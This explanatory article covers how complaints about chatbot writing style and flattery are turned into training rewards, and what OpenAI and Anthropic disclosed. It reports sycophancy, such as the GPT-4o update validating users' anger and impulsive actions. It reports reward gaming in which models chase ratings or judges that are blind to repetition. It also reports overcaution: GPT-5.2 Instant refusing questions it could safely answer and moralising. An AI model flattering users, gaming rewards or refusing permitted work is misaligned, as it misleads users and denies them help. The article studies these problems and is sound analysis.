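# Using complaints about AI writing style to train language models

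## What users complain about and how a complaint can become a reward

Many users dislike the recognisable writing style of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They report that the models repeat the same phrases, flatter users and write every answer to a formula. Companies and researchers try to convert this dislike into a score, then adjust the model until its text scores better. This is difficult because a complaint usually concerns many answers, while a training score usually rates a single answer.

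A *tic* here means a word, phrase, sentence pattern or tone that a model uses far more often than its readers want. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review covering eight developers, adds two conditions. The expression must have little to do with what the passage needs, and an observer must have seen it repeatedly, either across comparable answers or within one long conversation.

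### Three kinds of complaint

The most familiar complaints are about repeated wording, especially the contrast "It's not X, it's Y", which often denies something nobody had proposed. slhck, a blogger who works with Claude all day, lists it next to "Honest caveat: X". The contrast annoys people in other languages too. Il Post's *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (2026) covers the Italian version, and Wu and colleagues found Chinese users arguing about it on Weibo. Users also complain about single words. Claude began calling assumptions and paragraphs "load-bearing", a builder's term for a wall that holds up a structure. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) cites one user's count of 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 in its successor, Opus 4.7. One person's count is weak evidence for a 24-fold rise, but a bug report and a forum thread with 229 comments make it hard to doubt that the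 word became more common.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the work deserve. Jadhav retells a bug report from July 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked whether it should delete some code. The user typed "Yes please" and got the reply "You're absolutely right!", though the user had given an instruction, not made a claim that could be right or wrong. That case is harmless, and it is as much a verbal tic as it is flattery. Wu and colleagues distinguish tics from sycophancy because a model can flatter in a sentence it never repeats, and can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim. Counting phrases is enough to find a tic, but to find sycophancy someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

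Flattery can also do harm. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which the review summarises, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Participants who received validating advice became less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. This is a problem for using ratings to train models not to flatter.

Users also complain about tone. In its release announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the previous model could sound "preachy" and "cringe", and promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by assuring them that they weren't broken. Goedecke, in *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, objects instead to runs of short, punchy sentences and contrasts in which every line is written as a crushing one-liner. Alex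 Mahadevan, a media-literacy journalist whom Marina Adami interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, complains of sweeping emotional statements with no content.

### Why a single answer hides the problem

Goedecke thinks a little of this style is good but overuse grates. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and corporate communication, published Claude's list of its own habits. The same point appears in the entry on dramatic sentence fragments: "Each instance reads fine alone; the tell only registers in aggregate".

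Suppose a phrase appears once in 30% of a model's answers. Someone who reads 20 answers in a day sees it about six times (0.3 × 20), and if the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least three times is about 96%. A rater (a person who judges answers for training) sees it at most once when judging one answer, and 70% of the time doesn't see it at all.

Comparing two answers is of limited help. At the same 30% rate, neither answer contains the phrase in 49% of comparisons and both do in 9%. Only the remaining 42% compare an answer with the phrase to one without it, and there the rater judges a single occurrence, which may well read as crisp or warm. The rater can sincerely prefer that answer and still come to hate the phrase after seeing it for a week.

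In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) wonders whether Claude's voice grew out of a few million choices of sentence A over sentence B, but doubts it because centuries of readers rewarding the authors they liked never pushed human writing in that direction. However, readers judge whole books, while a rater may judge only a few paragraphs. The raters' choices could therefore have produced Claude's voice even if nobody wants to read it at length. This is only a possibility, since nobody has traced Claude's style to its raters.

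There is some evidence that raters tend to prefer the words people complain about. The linguist Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, both of Florida State University, ran their own version of the rating exercise with English speakers from the Global South, recruited to resemble the industry's workforce. The Reuters Institute reports that these raters preferred texts containing AI buzzwords, except for "delve" and "nuanced", perhaps because those two were already notorious. If so, raters can apply an annoyance they picked up elsewhere when judging a single answer, and a well-known tic should be easier to train away than a new one.

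Automatic checks also often miss patterns that recur across many texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a scoring item for "response repetition", where an annotator gives an answer 1 if it keeps restating its conclusion and 0 if the repetition is limited. A thousand answers that each used "load-bearing" once would all get a 0. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a filter that stops a model from looping within one text but can't detect a pattern spread over many.

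*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a reward that compares answers with each other. The model writes six answers to one prompt, and each answer that passes a quality threshold earns credit for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar other answer. The reward still covers only one prompt at a time, and six answers with different content but the same opening phrase would probably count as diverse.

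### How developers train a model on judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. After this stage it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on answers and on judgements of answers.

The simplest training material is a set of good replies written as examples. Supervised fine-tuning on these replies makes the model more likely to produce similar text. A developer who wanted less flattery would supply replies that assess a draft without excessive praise.

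Judging answers takes less work than writing them, so developers also collect *preference pairs*, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better by a rater. People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers use these judgements to train a separate *reward model* to score any answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

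Neither method needs the rater's reasons. If the winning answer was correct and flattering, training can reinforce both qualities, and only many other pairs can separate them.

A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, makes the reasons explicit. A *model judge*, a language model that rates or compares another model's answers, often does the scoring because it can work through far more text than people can. But in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training one small Qwen model on rubric scores made it more repetitive, raising its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6 (lower is better). The paper attributes such increases to judges that are insensitive to repeated wording. Its method, which compares answers in pairs and trains in planned stages, brought the score down to 7.5.

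### From complaint to reward in four steps

A user might complain that a model "praises everything I write". To use such complaints in training, a developer has to collect them, name a pattern in them, measure that pattern in the model's answers, and reward or penalize it.

A complaint that the model praises everything may arrive as a thumbs-down, a bug report or a forum post. A thumbs-down doesn't capture the pattern, because the company receives only one reply with one compliment, which the draft may have deserved. A forum post describes the pattern but often leaves out the draft, the replies and the exact version of the model. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can work out from posts how common the problem is, because the number of conversations without a complaint is unknown. Users who liked the praise presumably didn't report it.

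Someone must then decide what counts as the fault. A list of phrases such as "great question" is easy to check, but it catches deserved compliments and misses flattery that is phrased differently. Anthropic has chosen broader definitions. Willison (2026) quotes its description of a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, which looks for "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". That is close to what the user meant, but the classifier also looks for pushing back, holding a position under challenge and speaking frankly, so the original complaint is only one of its four criteria.

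If a pattern is named too narrowly, the wording can change while much of the problem remains, as in OpenAI's before-and-after example of the San Francisco question. The company presents the new answer as an improvement because it drops the line about not being broken. But the new answer keeps much of the unrequested reassurance. Its first sentence still includes the assurance that the trouble usually isn't "something wrong with them", and the end of the answer contains "Not a personal failure."

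For measurement, Wu and colleagues propose two figures. One is the share of answers that contain the pattern:

I = (answers containing the pattern) / (all eligible answers)

One measure counts every answer that contains the pattern, and the other counts only those in which an annotator finds it unwarranted. If 120 of 200 replies to users' drafts contain praise, and annotators think 50 of them overdo it, the first measure gives 60% and the second gives 25%. The complaint is about the 25%, and annotators must know how good each draft was to identify those replies.

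An average rate of sycophancy can hide large differences between subjects. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates also don't measure whether a model praises everything. If a model gives the same warm paragraph to a strong essay and a weak one, half of its praise will be marked as deserved. Submitting both essays and checking whether the praise changes would be a better test.

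In the last step, the developer writes example replies, builds preference pairs in which the measured reply wins, or adds a rubric item against undeserved praise. This turns the user's complaint into a score or a choice between two texts, and a model can do well on either without assessing work honestly. It could respond coldly to every draft, invent faults, or reword its compliments so that the check misses them. The new penalty also has to compete with older rewards that can favour flattery. Sharma and colleagues, in research that Wu and colleagues review, found that answers matching a user's stated view often win higher ratings. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update to its GPT-4o model after the problem had not shown up in its preference signals.

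### Instructions and filters

Training takes time, and Jadhav observes that the fix arrives only with a new model. Until then, users can put style instructions in their prompts, or use ready-made ones from companies, without changing the model. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported on 20 August that writing style was the top complaint on two Claude forums and that Anthropic had released a "Concise" output style the same day.

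Accounts differ on how well instructions work. Jadhav says that Claude Code reads users' standing rules and ignores them, and slhck finds that asking for plain English only sometimes helps. Confluence had more success describing the general habit than forbidding a particular phrase. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) got much better results with a single line in Italian telling Claude models to avoid the "not X, but Y" family. Its frequency fell by 72% in speeches, 70% in argumentative essays and 48% in promotional texts, though the last drop could easily be due to chance. The setting may explain the difference. Boggia asked for single pieces on set topics, while the complaints come mostly from long working sessions, where slhck finds the style gets worse.

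A filter works while the model is writing. When a forbidden pattern appears, the filter built by Paech and colleagues backs up to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model choose again. It can handle more than 8,000 patterns, and a softer setting still allows "tapestry" when the user has asked for an essay on tapestries. It reduced generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. A filter also works only on faults that can be written as patterns, which is easy for "voice barely above a whisper" but hard for praise out of proportion to the work.

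Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the effect lasts without reminders and requires no extra computation per answer. Boggia fine-tuned a small open model on plainly worded example answers and cut the same construction by about 98%, to well below the rate in human writing. An earlier attempt with DPO on 570 preference pairs made the construction more frequent. The instruction test used different models, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which remedy works better. A user can delete an instruction that misfires, but a mistake in training affects everyone who uses the model, including people who had no complaint.

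It therefore matters whom the complaints represent. Wu and colleagues note that programming and role-play forums value different styles, and many users post in neither. It also matters whether the signal can be gamed, either by people who want to steer the model or through a shortcut to a high score during training, as with the repetitive Qwen model. The remaining worry is the *substitute tic*, an overused pattern that appears or grows after another is suppressed. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appear in that model's articles at least twice as often as in comparable human ones. The total alone doesn't show which of these habits the model inherited and which, if any, grew as its use of em-dashes fell.

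## What companies report about complaints and the changes they made

Only a developer can see which rewards it used in training, how much each one counted and what its testers thought before a launch. Outsiders therefore learn how complaints lead to changes in a model mostly from the companies themselves, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. Their accounts vary widely in detail. OpenAI traces an odd word to a particular reward in one account, but gives little more than before-and-after examples in another, a product announcement.

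### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon called the new version sycophantic. OpenAI agreed, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI had issued earlier that week.

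OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could move this fast because it still had a less flattering model to restore, so it didn't have to wait on retraining the new one to flatter less.

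During training, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for example on whether it is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

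A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank review of a bad poem 0.8 and a gushing review 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the frank review scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the gushing review scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The primary reward's scores are the same in both cases, but at 40% they no longer determine which review training reinforces. Two changes can therefore each look fine when tested alone but cause this problem together. If each moves 20% of the weight to signals that favour agreement, the frank review still scores higher after either change, but lower after both.

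OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual review, which had four main parts:

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed collections of prompts, covered subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality.
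- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and the company looked at their thumbs, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

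The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

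The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the update had improved the model. OpenAI admits that the test lacked the right signals for sycophancy, but this only partly explains the problem. One of the signals it did have was thumbs data, which the company had also just used to train the model. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, training on their clicks produces more flattery and more clicks, so the update was likely to score well whether it had made the model better or worse. The testers' opinions at least came from a different source. OpenAI says some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, and seems to imply that this distracted them. It seems just as likely that they had noticed the sycophancy and described it as a matter of style.

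The people who tried the update in the test and those who complained about it afterwards were all ChatGPT users, so "what users want" is not much of a guide. OpenAI says it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A compliment that gets a click on the first day may irritate the user by the fifth. The next section covers experiments on user ratings that bear on how general this problem is.

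OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

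OpenAI also said that it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, but it did not explain how it would measure this, which is the hard part. It also promised to let users choose among several default personalities, which seems a sensible response to the difficulty of pleasing 500 million people with a single tone. One of these personalities later introduced a new verbal tic that OpenAI had to deal with.

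### The em dash instruction

By late 2025, many readers took the em dash, the long dash common in ChatGPT's answers, as a sign that a machine had written the text. heise's *Sam Altman* says the dashes turned up in school essays, emails and advertising copy, among other places, and that this may have embarrassed the supposed authors. So some of the people complaining wanted to pass the text off as their own. They needed the dashes gone altogether, while readers who merely found them tiresome would have been happy with fewer. Asking ChatGPT to leave the dashes out apparently didn't work.

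In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. heise quotes the company's confirmation, which includes the same condition. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI had not made ChatGPT use fewer em dashes by default. Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using them despite the instruction. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write a formal apology for "ruining the em dash", which contained an em dash.

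A developer can train a model to obey this instruction by rewarding it for leaving out dashes when a user has asked it to. That doesn't directly train the model to use fewer dashes in other conversations. To change the default, the developer would have to decide how many dashes are too many and penalise the excess for everyone, including people who like them. Gizmodo suspects that OpenAI now gives custom instructions more weight, which fits the company's advertising of GPT-5.1 as better at following instructions. Gizmodo also suspects that OpenAI can't work out where the dashes come from, but this is harder to support, because OpenAI may have preferred to leave the choice to users.

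A setting changes answers only for the people who use it. It doesn't help people who never open their settings, or those who have to read what others generate. As the two outlets report them, neither Altman's post nor the company's confirmation includes a failure rate, so failures like those in the counterexamples could be rare or common.

### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI changed a default for ChatGPT's most-used model with GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March 2026. Users had complained that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could safely answer and moralised before answering others. They also disliked its tone, which OpenAI describes as overbearing and prone to unwarranted assumptions about what users intend or feel. The company presents the new model as a direct response to this feedback.

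The complaint about preaching was partly about what the model would do, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A user asks for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". The old model first declines to help with hitting a real target at long range, then offers general physics and asks whether the question concerns a game or real archery. The new one asks for details such as the arrow's mass and the distance to the target, and calculates that an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance. OpenAI describes the improvement as the loss of a lengthy preamble, but that preamble announced a restriction, which the new model also drops. The restriction may well have been silly, but the example shows that a company acting on complaints about tone can end up changing its safety behaviour. People who were content with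 the caution had little reason to send feedback.

The examples OpenAI picked to show the new style at its best still contain some of the familiar habits. In the example about baseball, the old answer uses the "not just X" contrast twice, once in the line "It's not just a signing", and the new answer uses it three times. The new answer is still better overall because it gets the facts right, while the old one describes a deal from the previous year.

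In the example about finding love in San Francisco, the user asks a one-line question. The new model's reply describes what the user tends to want from relationships, "based on how you talk" about them, and adds that they are moving to New York soon. These remarks may be justified if ChatGPT drew on memories of earlier conversations. Otherwise, they are the kind of assumption that OpenAI says it set out to reduce.

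OpenAI discloses much more about accuracy than about style. It ran two internal accuracy evaluations, one of which turned user complaints into a test by using anonymised conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On those conversations, the new model's rate of hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, was 22.5% lower with web access and 9.6% lower without. The announcement gives no comparable figures for tone, such as how often phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." appeared or what share of answers people found preachy before and after the change. OpenAI also does not disclose whether it changed the tone with example answers, preference pairs, a rubric or a new system prompt.

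The company says that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. That is fair for standard benchmarks, but the method it used for factual errors seems suited to tone too. It could collect conversations that users had flagged as preachy, give both models the same prompts, and have people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It may have done this without publishing the results.

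OpenAI admits that ChatGPT can still sound stilted or overly literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean. All the examples of improved tone are in English, so the announcement gives Japanese and Korean speakers little reason to think that the smoother style extends to their languages.

### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, is OpenAI's most detailed account of a tic. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and staff decided to check the model for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company doesn't report any complaints about goblins in particular, so the check might have missed them without the researcher's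 request.

A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the word may still have been too rare for most users to see. At the time, the company did not find the numbers especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time investigators found that the mentions were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension through its use of language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

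The prompt accounted for some of this, since a model told to be playful will use sillier metaphors. But the word had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

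That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was or how often answers with goblins won individual comparisons. The audit also can't fully separate the effect of the word from the effect of the rest of the answer. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have raised the reward. Investigators could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The distinction makes little difference to how the habit spread, because training reinforces the whole of a high-scoring answer, including words that didn't raise its score.

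The model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. OpenAI tracked these mentions under both conditions during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce the answers in both conditions, so a habit learned under one prompt can spread to others. A developer therefore can't count on a reward for a style to affect only the answers given to users who asked for that style.

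OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen a habit and carry it into later training:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. The developer reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on these examples makes the word more likely still.

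Once "goblin" is in the example answers, a later model can learn it even if no human likes the word and the model was never trained with the reward that started the process. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no totals, so the loop is a well-supported explanation, but nobody outside the company can judge its strength.

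OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. OpenAI attributes the drop to withdrawing the personality, which is plausible because the personality had produced two thirds of the mentions. The drop is not evidence about whether the training changes worked. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone found the cause, so it didn't benefit from those changes. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed the mentions immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

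The account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair, so it's unclear whether new tics replaced the old ones. The investigators started with two words and had to add at least four more animals and monsters. A *banlist* is a list of words that a model is to stop using, and a filter built on one misses any whimsical metaphor that isn't listed. Removing the reward should help more, since it deals with the cause. OpenAI could easily count whether other playful words became more common afterwards, but it hasn't reported doing so.

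### Claude's dense prose

In 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude complained instead that its writing was hard to follow. In June, the blogger at slhck.info (2026) described a document that Claude had revised. It opened with a table of changes, before any context, and the body was written as a refutation of points the reader had never seen. The blogger also collected phrases in what users call "Claudish", such as "the prior runs the other way", and thought the model seemed to be proving its reasoning instead of informing anyone. In August, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) gathered a week of similar Reddit posts, some from people who had gone back to older models. The site, which also covers ChatGPT and Gemini, exists to document what is wrong with AI, so its selection can't show how common the view was.

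*Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports comments made in September by an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, most likely Jackson Kernion (the site prints the name only in Chinese characters). Asked why Claude Opus 4.6 had been the last of the company's models to write well, the engineer said that Anthropic had optimised the later ones more for maths and code, and had also trained them extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models. The later models had learned to write for a reader with far more working memory than a person has. The engineer compared this to how people who talk only among themselves develop a way of speaking that outsiders struggle to follow.

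Kernion traces the problem to the rewards, some of which favour text that helps a model and others text that helps a person. The article doesn't describe these rewards in detail, but one could produce dense prose if, for example, a model earned it whenever a second model used its explanation to complete a task. The first model would then lose nothing by leaving an abbreviation undefined or omitting a link between two sentences, as long as the second could fill the gap. If shorter text also saved computation, leaving things out would be an advantage. Kernion argues that the more of this training a model gets, the more the developer has to reward concise explanations that people can easily read.

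This has some outside support. Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that models rely more than people do on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down, and they too point to training for maths, code and reasoning (summarised in Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*). But pressure to be brief doesn't obviously explain why some answers got longer. Anthropic warns developers in *Prompting best practices* that Opus 5's answers run longer by default than those of earlier models. A model can write dense sentences and still give long answers, but then something besides compression must be adding the length.

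In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) says he thinks Fable 5 and Opus 5 write bulleted lists without the bullets, squeezing short, curt points into paragraphs. (Fable, like Opus and Sonnet, is a line of Claude models.) He blames this partly on Fable 5's system prompt, which told the model to write reports and explanations without bullets unless the user asked for a list. If he is right, Anthropic's correction for over-formatted answers, which people had complained about, produced a new fault, because the model kept writing list-like points without the layout that made them readable. Anthropic relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1. But it also advises developers, who write their own system prompts, about the density of Fable 5.1's writing, so the rule in Anthropic's own apps can't be the whole cause.

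Anthropic has also used the system prompt to discourage individual words. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a new instruction in the prompt for Fable 5.1 for Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that they come off as disingenuous. Breunig calls this a hot fix, a quick patch to a product already in use. He guesses that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late for training, as happened with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

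DAIR.AI Academy's *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces a definition of mannered prose that Anthropic wrote for its customers: "Mannered prose substitutes metaphor and flourish for direct statement." A mannered writer calls a parameter worth varying "a dial worth turning", and prefers "this point earns its keep" to "this point still matters". Anthropic objects that such phrases show off the writer instead of serving the reader, and that metaphors bring in connotations the writer did not choose. It recommends using the literal phrase whenever there is one. Customers can paste the whole definition into a prompt or just ask Claude to remove all mannered prose.

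This definition is a much better way to describe the complaint than a banlist. It would catch "load-bearing" and whatever metaphor replaced it, and a person or a model judge could apply it sentence by sentence. But it covers only part of what people were complaining about, because a paragraph can be entirely literal and still leave out half the steps in its reasoning. It is also an instruction for users, so we can't tell from it how Anthropic trains its models.

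Instructions of this kind go out of date. Anthropic's guide for developers still includes a sample prompt that discourages bullet points and heavy formatting, but warns against using it on Fable 5.1. That model already formats less than its predecessors, so an instruction that a developer added in 2025 to reduce formatting, and never removed, can now strip out structure that the content needs.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. According to Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5 and said that the new model was better at it. Kernion, an Anthropic employee, said that the company had found a better balance and that no model since Opus 4.6 had written so well. This is a fairly modest claim for an employee discussing a new product, since it doesn't mean that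 Opus 5.5 writes better than Opus 4.6. Six days later, in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both wrote more clearly than the previous generation. It supports its claims about coding with test scores, such as a rise from 10.3% to 70.6% on one benchmark, while for clarity it offers the impressions of early testers, who found Sonnet 5.5 a better partner for collaboration. Franzen's independent count, which a later section examines, confirms that some of the old patterns became rarer between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

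Another complaint about Claude is anecdotal. In *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?*, the programmer Bram Cohen writes that the models became argumentative with Opus 4.7, improved slightly with Opus 4.8 and were insufferable by Fable. He says they treated conversations as debates, added caveats about things he hadn't said and tried to get the last word. Cohen also showed some of Fable's replies to Opus 4.6, which agreed that they were obnoxious. This is weak additional evidence because, although he says he gave no hint of the answer he wanted, he chose the replies and was asking a chatbot to endorse his irritation.

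Cohen wonders whether a clumsy attempt to reduce sycophancy made Claude quarrelsome. This is plausible because a reward for disagreeing with users who are wrong could also teach a model to quibble with users who are right. Anthropic's sycophancy classifier, described in the previous section, counts willingness to push back as a good sign. But nobody has shown that Anthropic trained Claude on that measure, or that doing so had this effect. Cohen also suggests excessive safety training, too many Reddit arguments in the data, and the emphasis on coding as possible causes. The last is close to Kernion's explanation of the dense prose.

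### How much weight company accounts can bear

Anyone with enough ChatGPT transcripts could have counted mentions of goblins and noticed the rise, but only OpenAI could divide its traffic by personality, compare the scores that a reward gave to answers on the same task, and search the data of a model it hadn't yet released. Several internal measurements support its conclusion about the Nerdy reward. That is much stronger evidence than it had for its explanation of the GPT-4o update, which relied on a plausible cause and a bad outcome.

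None of these accounts includes a proper control. To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI would have to train and compare two copies of the model that differed only in that reward, but the update it describes changed several things at once. The fix for the goblins also combined withdrawing a personality, deleting a reward and filtering data. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic made its model faster, cheaper and better at coding as well as clearer, so the improvement in style can't be credited to any particular change in the rewards. Kernion's explanation may be correct, but it is an informed insider's opinion, and IT之家 reports no experiment that tested it.

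The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI reports the rise of "goblin" as a percentage without a base rate, and illustrates the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant with conversations it selected. None of the companies mentions a complaint it looked into and decided to ignore, though there must be many. In each case, the company also had a remedy to announce. OpenAI explained the problem with the GPT-4o update after withdrawing it, and wrote about the goblins after retiring the Nerdy personality. Kernion's comments appeared the day after Opus 5.5 went on sale. The companies tend to mention failed attempts only after a later one has worked, as when Altman wrote that ChatGPT "finally" did as it was told about em dashes.

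## Ratings, reactions and public posts: whom they represent and how they can be gamed

OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o suggests that such ratings can push a model towards flattery, but the company didn't say how many users rate answers or who they are. Meta and several university groups have published figures that help answer both questions. Few users leave feedback, and a model trained on it can learn to please those users without giving better answers.

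### Who leaves feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages written by Meta's AI chatbot receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message. The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as they say goodbye. Someone who only uses the chatbot to fix spreadsheets presumably leaves very few.

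Thumbs ratings have similar gaps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied them in Meta's social chat apps, where users talk to AI characters. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed, even though the question may have made that answer possible. A missing thumbs-up is therefore hard to interpret. Copying has the same problem, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026). Users may be satisfied with an answer without copying it, and some answers attract reactions more readily than others.

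Side-by-side votes at least require people to look at an alternative. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and has them vote for the better one. But its visitors come to evaluate models, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, and their conversations are shorter than ordinary ones, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. A visitor's vote on two answers to a riddle doesn't show whether either model's style would become tiresome over a month of office work.

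Follow-up messages, such as "that's wrong" or "make it shorter", cover more ordinary use. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for such messages in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. It found dissatisfaction in 9.1% of these conversations and satisfaction in 3.7%. Most WildChat conversations end after a single exchange, so only about 2% of all WildChat conversations contain either signal.

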